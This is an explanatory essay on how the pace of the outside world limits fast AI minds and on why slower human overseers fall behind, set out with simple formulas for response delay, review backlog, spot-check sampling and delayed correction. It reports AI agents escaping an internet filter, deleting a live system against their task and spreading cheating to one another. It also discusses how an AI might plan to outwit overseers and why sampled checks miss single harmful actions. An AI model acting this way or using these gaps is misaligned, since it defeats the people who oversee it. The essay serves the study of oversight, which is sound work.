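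Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match what an expert achieved in 40. The 2.3 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied so much between problems. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

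Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results in numbers, decide in advance when it would abandon an experiment, and read more widely. It was 1.38 times as efficient as at the highest ordinary setting and cost 53% more. The range for the efficiency gain was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. At the recent rate of progress, waiting 1.4 months for a better model would have brought the same improvement.

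A researcher who can predict a result may not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. A simple guess is that each score will equal the one before it. The best models closed half the gap between that guess's error and the lowest possible error. The lowest possible error is at least a third of the simple guess's error, because rerunning an experiment with different random numbers changes the score in ways that no amount of thinking can predict.

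The models combined known methods well but found no fundamentally new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the scientific literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the problems may not have required any. It is unclear whether longer thinking would help a model find a new idea when it needs one.

### Counting coffee mugs

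*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in sets of four similar versions, and at least three out of four people had solved the original question in each set, typically in about a minute. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

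The strictest score is the chance that a model answers correctly sixteen times in a row, four times on each of four versions. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

A likely reason is that the model converts the picture into numbers before it starts to reason. If those numbers don't capture the steam above one of the mugs, the model is still working from the same faulty record when it reasons for longer. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, so the models couldn't zoom in. A model that could zoom in might make better use of extra time, but it would be collecting more data as well as thinking more.

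Better models made far more difference than extra reasoning did. On the visual questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5%, Fable 5.2, which came out about two months later, scored 62.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. On single attempts at all the questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7%. Giving the small model four attempts, and counting any correct answer as a success, raised its score to 83.6%. This closed about half the gap, but it relied on someone who already knew the answers to identify the correct attempt.

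People had the opposite weaknesses. In the larger pool from which Kelly and colleagues chose the final questions, people were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones. A model that easily handles a long deduction may therefore fail at something a person sees at a glance, and an extra hour may not help.

### Where time can replace ability

Chess is ideal for extra thinking time because the board and the rules contain everything a player needs to know, and a computer can work through the consequences of a move without waiting for anyone. That is why the ordinary computers of 1997 could make up for their weakness with extra time. Mathematics is similar, because a proof needs no new observations and a computer can check it. As an example of recent AI progress, Kelly and colleagues cite Levent Alpöge's formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous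 conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Extra time helps less when a mind can't tell whether it is making progress. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, telling models whether each answer was right helped most with exam questions and software repairs, where the feedback could guide their next attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the model had to work out for itself what counted as success.

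Long tasks also give errors more chances to creep in. Ord suggests that an AI agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. If T is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, then

chance of success = (1/2)<sup>task length / T</sup>

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete only one in sixteen four-hour tasks. Running the agent faster would not change its success rate, and its failures would come sooner. Extra thinking would help if the agent used it to find its mistakes before building on them.

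Planning to outwit human overseers would involve both problems that thinking can solve and problems that require new information. A fast mind could use what it had read to prepare for many ways that people might respond, and spend the equivalent of years of human thought refining each plan. But it couldn't work out by reasoning alone whether a particular employee checks a particular log on Fridays, so it would have to look for evidence, ask someone, or wait and see.

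## Where the outside world sets the pace

The main objection to the slow-motion analogy is that a fast mind still has to wait for events in the outside world. It may spend years of subjective time on a plan and still have to wait until Friday to learn whether an employee checks a log. Critch asks people to imagine machines that decide and act 10 million times faster than humans, but fast decisions don't speed up motors, cell cultures or human beings.

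One of Critch's readers pointed out that a moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed, so making a movement 100 times faster takes about 10,000 times the energy. Suppose a robot moves a one-kilogram tool half a metre in one second, speeding up for half the distance and slowing down for the rest. The tool reaches one metre a second, and the motor supplies about one watt. To make the same movement in a hundredth of a second, the tool must reach 100 metres a second, and the motor must supply about a million watts. The acceleration rises to about 2,000 times that of gravity, which would tear most robots apart.

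The same reader imagined an AI seizing a military drone that normally needs an operator's permission to fire. The AI would no longer have to wait for that permission, but the drone would still fly and turn only as fast as its motors allowed. To get much faster drones, the AI would have to build them and their power supply with existing, slow machines. The reader accepted that the AI might still do far more damage with ordinary drones by choosing better tactics.

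An AI that needs human help also has to wait for humans. Another reader found this more worrying than reassuring, because it gives an advantage to AI systems that can manage without people, and to people who let them. The reader compared a hundredfold speed gap to a war or a business rivalry in which one side gets only four days for every year the other side gets.

### Thinking time and waiting time

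A simple formula separates the part of a project that a faster mind can shorten from the part it can't:

project time = thinking time / k + waiting time

Suppose a project needs 90 days of thinking at human speed and 10 days of waiting for laboratory results. People would finish it in 100 days. A mind with k = 10 would need 9 days of thinking and 10 of waiting, or 19 in all. With k = 1,000, the thinking would shrink to about two hours, but the project would still take just over 10 days. The hundredfold increase in speed from k = 10 to k = 1,000 saves only about nine days, as Amdahl's law predicts.

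At k = 1,000, however, the mind has 27 subjective years to think during those 10 days of waiting, and it may be able to use that time to shorten the wait. If the laboratory work consists of five two-day experiments, better planning might reduce the number of experiments needed to two.

| Project | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days of thinking, five two-day experiments | 100 days | 19 days | 10.1 days |
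| 90 days of thinking, two two-day experiments | 94 days | 13 days | 4.1 days |
| 10 days of thinking, 90 days of waiting | 100 days | 91 days | 90 days |

The faster a mind thinks, the more it gains from needing fewer experiments. Skipping three experiments saves a person 6% of the time, but saves the fastest mind 60%. There is some evidence that AI can need fewer experiments than people do. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experimental computing time of the best human attempts.

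### What thought cannot hurry

In his essay *Thinkism* (2008), the writer Kevin Kelly named the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering people who expected a Singularity, a burst of progress in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Even in one of their own scenarios, laboratory work and delivery take longer than the AI's thinking. A new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours more. It then emails rush orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better ones.

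Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading all the published biology, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and experimenters can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can run a simulated cell at high speed, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells.

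This is a good argument against an overnight transformation, but a much weaker reason to "relax", which Kelly recommends. He accepts that AI could greatly speed up discovery, and fifty years of progress in five could leave people badly unprepared even if every experiment took its normal time.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tries to specify what would limit millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a human. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it runs out of planes. The limits he lists are slow experiments, missing data, human rules and habits, the laws of physics, and systems that are too complex to predict.

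Some systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in measuring them grow very quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. A mind that thinks faster but has the same measurements can't forecast any further ahead.

Rules and habits can cause long delays even when the science is finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of Pfizer's Covid vaccine. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. An AI could have checked the results in minutes, but that would not have made the meeting happen sooner.

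Better thinking may reduce the number of failed trials more than it shortens each trial. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* notes that only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI raised that rate to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs. But each trial would take as long as before, so a patient waiting for a particular drug would get it no sooner.

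Animal research has similar limits. Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* quotes Martin Borch Jensen, a biotech founder, who expects AI to struggle wherever scientists can't collect data at scale. For instance, they still need living animals to study how several organs work together.

Amodei thinks that many of these limits will weaken with time, because intelligence also helps in finding new ways to experiment. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay seems to have come from a missing idea rather than slow cells. Amodei guesses that about one discovery of this importance happens each year, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate at least tenfold. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion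 of the essay, thought even this too cautious. They doubted that anyone could be sure a bottleneck would remain after far more intellectual effort than civilisation has ever spent on it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), emphasise the delay between inventing something and using it widely, and compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take a similarly long time to adapt to AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This is a strong reason to expect slow change across an economy, but it applies less to a small group that can start using a new model the day it is ready, such as an AI company or a gang of hackers.

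### Ways around the wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some experiments must happen one after another and that human trials are hard to speed up. They still think AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. One reason is that overall progress doesn't depend on the slowest field. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics and computer science could move very quickly.

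Mathematics already gives an idea of what happens when researchers don't have to wait for a laboratory. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on a single day in October 2026. Many came with proofs that a computer could check. The next day, three were withdrawn because of a sign error.

In slower fields, AI researchers could reanalyse old data or replace some experiments with simulations. The program AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken millions of years of researchers' time to measure. This is strong evidence that computing can replace laboratory work, but AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Its predictions also leave out some details that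 matter for drugs and that experiments reveal.

Where experiments are still necessary, researchers can run many at once. If the five experiments in the example above did not depend on one another's results, a laboratory with enough equipment could finish them all in two days. AI researchers could also put a huge amount of thought into choosing the most useful experiments, and later use robots to carry them out.

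How much all this helps depends on whether thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratory work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula in which it can:

research effort = C<sup>0.7</sup> × P<sup>0.3</sup>

Here C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical labour and equipment. In their model, making technology advance ten times faster requires about 21.5 times the research effort, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If P stays the same, C has to grow about 80 times to produce that much research effort. This is still far less than the ten-million-fold growth in research effort that they expect in their conservative scenario.

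The formula for project time gives a less optimistic answer, because no increase in k can remove the waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a similar possibility in a footnote, where researchers first do everything they can in parallel and then have to wait for experiments in series. Then ten million times as much research effort raises the yearly growth of technology from 1.5% to about 20%. This is a thirteenfold increase, but it doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. They admit that when this is included, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

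### Growth with a built-in delay

AI research is an especially important kind of digital work because better AI can help produce still better AI. This effect is weak while AI does little of the work. *Superintelligence 6*, a later set of notes from the Bostrom reading group, describes a hypothetical case in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, this saves 0.05% of their working time, which barely speeds up the next improvement.

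If AI did all the research, the effect could be very strong. A common model, in which A stands for the quality of AI software, is

growth of A per month = c × A<sup>1 + ε</sup>

where c sets the starting pace. When ε is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Li and colleagues use 0.39 as an illustration. The first doubling then takes about four months and each later one about 24% less than the last. These times add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite after 16.65 months.

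Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must break down before then. An older prediction from this kind of curve failed badly. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 1,000 to 2,000 years of population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Li and colleagues examined what happens if a new AI can't help with research until a fixed time after its invention, because developers have to train and deploy it first. They proved that in their model any such delay, however short, prevents infinite growth in finite time. If the delay is three months, the AI systems that will do research over the next three months have already been invented. Their quality is finite, so they can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of the three months after that, and so on.

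Growth nevertheless stays extremely fast. In the long run, the logarithm of A doubles every

delay × ln 2 / ln r

where r compares the gains from extra research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With Li and colleagues' illustrative value of 1.386 and a delay of three months, this is about 6.4 months. Suppose A has reached 10 times its original value. It would then reach 100 times after 6.4 months, 10,000 times after another 6.4, and 100 million times after 6.4 more. A person trying to follow these changes would get little comfort from knowing that A never becomes infinite.

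The theorem also depends on the delay staying fixed and on AI having no other, instant way to speed up research. If better AI kept shortening the time needed to train and deploy its successors, the proof would no longer apply.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Until recently, the main evidence on this question came from programmers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reviewed it in August 2026. A study by METR had found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed that April gave an average estimate of about 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, settled on an estimate of 2 times.

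Writing code faster doesn't necessarily produce better models sooner. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, therefore spent 11 weeks investigating progress at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test results, records of staff and computing power, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

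The exact number is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than ordinary work. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the published report to avoid helping its competitors.

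In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The formula for project time helps explain why. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, and the waits stay the same length, they have to do the thinking about 5.7 times as fast to finish the project 1.7 times as fast.

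The estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026 at under 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

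Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

These results count against the view that delays will keep AI's effect on research small, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the results also show that research can speed up much less than thinking does. Models write ten to several hundred times faster than people speak or read, while the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. AI research is also unusually easy to speed up, because its experiments run on computers. Even these experiments can take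 days, and a cancer trial can take years.

### Persuading people at their own pace

A fast mind can't speed up people either. While someone reads a sentence, a mind with k = 1,000 could spend an hour of subjective time on its reply, but the person would still read that reply at an ordinary pace and might then want until the next day to think about it.

The extra thinking might still make the reply more persuasive. One of Critch's readers suggested that a fast mind could consider each sentence from several angles and check facts online before speaking, yet still seem to the listener to answer at once.

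How long persuasion takes also depends on whether the people the mind has to persuade can decide at the same time. Suppose it needs five officials to approve a plan, and each takes a day to decide. The mind waits one day if it can ask all five at once, but if each official looks at the plan only after the previous one has approved it, the mind waits five days, whatever its k.

The wait is much shorter if any willing person can do the job. A mind that needs one person for an errand could ask thousands at once and hire the first who agreed. It would wait only for that person to accept and then run the errand.

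### Racing to exploit a software flaw

An attack on a computer system involves much less waiting. An AI can study a flaw, write a program to exploit it and send that program around the world without moving anything physical. The people responsible for each system still have to hear about the problem and install a fix, so this is where speed is most likely to give attackers an overwhelming advantage.

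Suppose developers publish a fix for a flaw in software that many websites use. The fix can help attackers, because comparing the new code with the old shows where the flaw was. If a human expert needs 48 hours to use this to build an attack, and a website's owner takes three days to install the fix, the attacker has one day to attack the site.

An AI with k = 100 would do the expert's work in about half an hour, leaving it almost three days. Raising k to 10,000 would cut the work to 17 seconds but add less than half an hour to the time left. At these speeds, the owner's delay matters far more than further increases in the attacker's speed.

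The owner can shorten that delay by letting a program install fixes as soon as they come out. They can also take the site offline until the fix is in place. This doesn't require understanding the flaw, but it keeps out legitimate users too.

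## Why a slower overseer falls behind

Taking a website offline is a crude defence. Someone overseeing an AI system usually wants it to keep working, so they have to notice when something is wrong, decide whether it matters and correct it in time. This is harder when the system is faster than its overseer. The system does more before a correction takes effect, it produces more than people can read, spot checks cover a smaller share of what it does, and corrections may arrive after the problem has changed. Each of these limits has a simple formula.

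### What happens before the stop

The response delay is the time from a system's action to the moment an overseer's correction takes effect. If the system acts at a steady rate, then

actions before the stop = rate × response delay

OpenAI has published an unusually exact figure for the last part of this delay. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's statement of 18 November 2026 on how it handles its most capable models, gives the same limit. If 1,000 agents are working on a job and each acts every two seconds, together they can take 17,500 actions in those 35 seconds.

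A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains why a cancelled job can continue for up to 35 seconds. An agent needs new output from the model for every step. When a monitoring program flags a job, it sends the job's number to Control Room, and the servers that run the model then refuse the job's next request. The delay occurs because the servers store permissions for a short time instead of checking them with every request. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. Even an immediate stop would not recall a sent email or restore a deleted file, and a program that the agent has already started may keep running.

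The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. Noticing the problem and making that decision can take far longer, as *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the internet, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

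OpenAI's stated aim is to raise alerts within 30 minutes and to stop a run if staff cannot clear the flag in that time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At one action every two seconds, these delays allow the following numbers of actions:

| Response delay | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (Control Room's limit) | 17 | 17,500 |
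| 12 minutes (the September alert) | 360 | 360,000 |
| 30 minutes (the target for alerts) | 900 | 900,000 |
| 2 hours 42 minutes (the September stop) | 4,860 | 4.9 million |

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, such as opening a file. If one in a thousand does some damage, the 17,500 actions include 17 or 18 harmful ones. Even if slow software keeps a faster mind from acting more often, the mind gains time to plan. At k = 10,000, it gets about four days of thinking in 35 seconds.

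### More than anyone can read

If work arrives faster than reviewers can deal with it, the unread pile grows for as long as this continues:

backlog = (arrival rate − review rate) × time

At 35 words a second, a single instance of GPT-6 Astra could write a million words in an eight-hour day. Someone who read four words a second without a break would get through 115,000 of them and end the day nearly 900,000 words behind. Nine such readers could keep pace, but they would have almost no time to stop and think about what they read.

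Reviewers also need spare time to keep delays short. In the standard model of a queue, where work arrives at random and some items take longer than others, the average time from arrival to finished review is

average delay = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate)

A team that can review 10 reports an hour and receives 9 finishes each one, on average, an hour after it arrives. If the agents work 10% faster, the team receives 9.9 reports an hour, and the average delay rises to ten hours. The team can still keep up in the long run, but a report of a problem may now go unread until the next day while the agents keep working.

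Theoretical computer scientists faced the volume problem in 2026. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the problem to AI tools, which have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems, even for people who don't understand those problems. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66% in a year. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000. The STOC committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for its 2027 conference, with perhaps many more if it did nothing, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

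If the committee could review only 800 papers a year and the number of submissions stayed at 1,665, it would have 865 unread papers after one year and 4,325 after five. A conference can't let a backlog build up, because authors expect an answer by a fixed date. STOC's call for papers gives a submission deadline of 2 November 2026, with decisions due by 1 February 2027, 91 days later. The committee has 99 members. If each paper needed three readers and members did all the reading, each member would read about 50 papers, or more than one every two days. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but unless the total effort grows, each paper gets less than half the attention it would have had before.

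The same thing can happen to anyone who reviews an AI system's work on a deadline. They may approve everything on time by reading it less carefully, so no backlog builds up to show that they have fallen behind.

STOC's committee tried to change both rates in the formula. To slow arrivals, it limited each author to five submissions and removed anonymity, so that authors would have to stand behind their work. Every paper also needs a video talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk and appear in the recording. Watching all the videos would take about 700 hours, but reviewers don't have to watch any of them, and they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video therefore takes up an author's time at human speed, however quickly an AI wrote the proof, but adds little work for reviewers. To speed up reviewing, the committee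 lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and earlier work, as long as people still make the judgements.

Nobody knows how many papers the limits deterred. The committee calls the limits experiments. Even with them in place, the final count was slightly above the top of the committee's range.

### What spot checks miss

An overseer who can't read everything can check a random sample. If f is the share of actions that the overseer checks and m is the number of bad ones, then

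chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>m</sup>

| Share checked | 1 bad action | 10 bad actions | 100 bad actions | 500 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Random checks are good at finding repeated misbehavior. An overseer who looks at only one action in a hundred will probably catch an agent that cheats in small ways all day. But if an agent does a single harmful thing, the same overseer will miss it 99 times out of 100.

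Suppose the system becomes ten times faster while the number of reviewers stays the same. The share of its actions they can check falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the same proportion of its actions are bad, there are also ten times as many bad actions, so the reviewers are about as likely as before to catch one in a given week. But the first one they catch is now, on average, the thousandth rather than the hundredth.

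An overseer's slowness matters more when a single action can do more damage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. A reviewer who checked one in a hundred of the agent's decisions would almost certainly have missed that one.

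On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses this example against Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing such harm, so a model would need to be as stealthy as they are. The reviewers answered that a single bad update had got past ordinary controls and reached millions of machines without anyone at CrowdStrike needing stealth. The example weakens the idea that an AI would have to deceive its overseers many times, and so give them many chances to catch it, though it doesn't show that Gemini was dangerous.

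### Corrections that come too late

Some problems grow while an overseer is trying to correct them. Suppose an AI agent orders stock for a chain of shops and mistakes its own large orders for a rise in demand, so each order leads it to place a larger one. A manager who wants to keep the agent running cuts its orders in proportion to the excess in the latest report. If the report is old, the excess has grown since and the cut is too small. After the excess is gone, old reports still show it, so the manager keeps cutting and the shelves empty.

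In the simplest mathematical version,

rate of change of the error = a × (error now) − b × (error τ ago)

where a is the rate at which the error grows on its own, b is the strength of the correction, and τ is the response delay. If b is no larger than a, the correction cannot overcome the growth. If b is too large, the error swings from one side to the other, further each time. A standard result in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, is that a workable value of b exists only when

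a × τ < 1

An error that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a, so the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. If the excess stock doubles every ten days, the manager's corrections must take effect within about 14 days. If a faster agent makes the excess double every day, the corrections must take effect within about 35 hours.

The manager's task gets difficult well before the delay reaches the maximum. With a delay of half the maximum, the correction works if b is between 1 and about 2.5 times a. At nine tenths of the maximum, b has to be between 1 and 1.17 times a, so the manager would need to know the growth rate very accurately to choose b.

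Errors can also grow because agents copy one another. In Vaid's networks of agents, the share that cheated roughly doubled every two rounds, so by this formula a proportional correction would have had to work within about three rounds. This is only a rough guide because the share can't keep doubling once most agents cheat.

Real AI agents are probably harder to steer than the formula suggests. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) model agents that adjust their own settings, switch between strategies, use outside tools and revise their goals while running. Each change can be safe alone if it happens slowly enough, but together they can make a system unstable. Eslami and Yu therefore derive limits that depend jointly on how fast the agent adapts, how often it switches and how long its delays are.

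The formula describes an overseer who responds only to the last report. A better overseer would estimate what has happened since then and allow for corrections that have not yet taken effect. This could work for any delay if the overseer had a perfect model of the system. If the model is imperfect, mistakes in the estimate grow at the same rate as the error itself, becoming about 1,000 times larger over a delay of ten doubling times.

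An outright shutdown avoids the problem of choosing the right strength. It doesn't have to match the size of the error, and it can't overshoot, so an old report is good enough as long as the overseer is right that something is wrong. It only has to come before the damage becomes unacceptable:

time to shut down = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(largest acceptable error / error at the start)

If the chain of shops can survive an excess 1,000 times larger than the first mistake, the manager has about ten doubling times to switch the agent off, compared with 1.44 to correct it while it runs. Stock exchanges rely on this advantage when they halt trading. However, a shutdown also stops the useful work and may harm people who depend on the system. The overseer therefore has a reason to hesitate, and any delay uses up some of the extra time. If making the system ten times faster also makes the error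 grow ten times as fast, both deadlines become ten times shorter.

### How carefully people check

The sampling formula holds only if an overseer recognises every bad action they look at. People miss some, especially when bad actions are rare. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small, regular jumps and had to report the occasional jump of double the usual length. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter afterwards.

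Help from a machine can make people less attentive still. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students with the aid also sometimes followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this overreliance on machines "automation bias".

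A random sample leaves out some bad actions, and reviewers fail to recognise some of the ones they check. When a reviewer checks a random 1% of actions, the chance of catching at least one of a hundred bad ones is 63% if they recognise every bad action they check, but 45% if they recognise only 59% of them.

There is less evidence on people who supervise AI agents, but it points the same way. In a study that draws on 14 interviews with experts in security, AI deployment and related fields, Bollinger and colleagues conclude that oversight gets worse as agents prove useful. Operators review the results less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The study summarizes expert opinion and published research, so it doesn't measure how fast oversight declines or how often this happens.

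Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks by default for permission before actions such as changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and it warned that people who see so many of them stop paying close attention. The approval rate doesn't prove this, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. A better test would be how often users refuse harmful requests.

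People seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience, according to other figures from Anthropic. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. That may be a sensible use of their attention at today's speeds, but the agent no longer waits for permission at each step, so oversight depends on users reacting in time.

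People can also approve decisions too quickly to check them properly. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

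If the officers' account is right, someone working at that pace could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Lavender itself didn't require that pace. The officers said their superiors pressed them to find more targets, so they didn't have enough time to make good use of their formal power to refuse one.

### Making the system wait

The four formulas describe an overseer trying to keep up with a system already running. But overseers can also decide what starts, what the system can access and when it must wait. An agent without access to a company's live database can't delete it, whether k is 10 or 10 million. If deleting it requires a person's approval, the agent can't do so before that person responds.

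Restricting access to live systems is a good answer to the claim that speed alone defeats oversight. The CrowdStrike update did so much damage because it could reach millions of computers at once, and Amazon blamed its outage on a user whose permissions were broader than they should have been. In both cases, tighter limits on access would have helped more than a faster reaction.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, accept that people cannot directly supervise systems that act faster than people can react. They describe human control as the ability to make informed choices with enough time to influence the system. They propose dividing decisions by risk. An AI could handle routine work such as data entry by itself, and could suggest decisions on moderately risky matters under human supervision. For the most dangerous decisions, such as the use of weapons, it would only advise, and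 a person would decide.

AI companies already apply some of this to their own research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Reviewers can then take as long as they need, because the run can't continue without them. Under OpenAI's rule for alerts, a run also stops if staff do nothing. If Control Room itself breaks down, it blocks the models' output. When an overseer is slow or absent, these defaults make the company lose working time instead of letting the system carry on.

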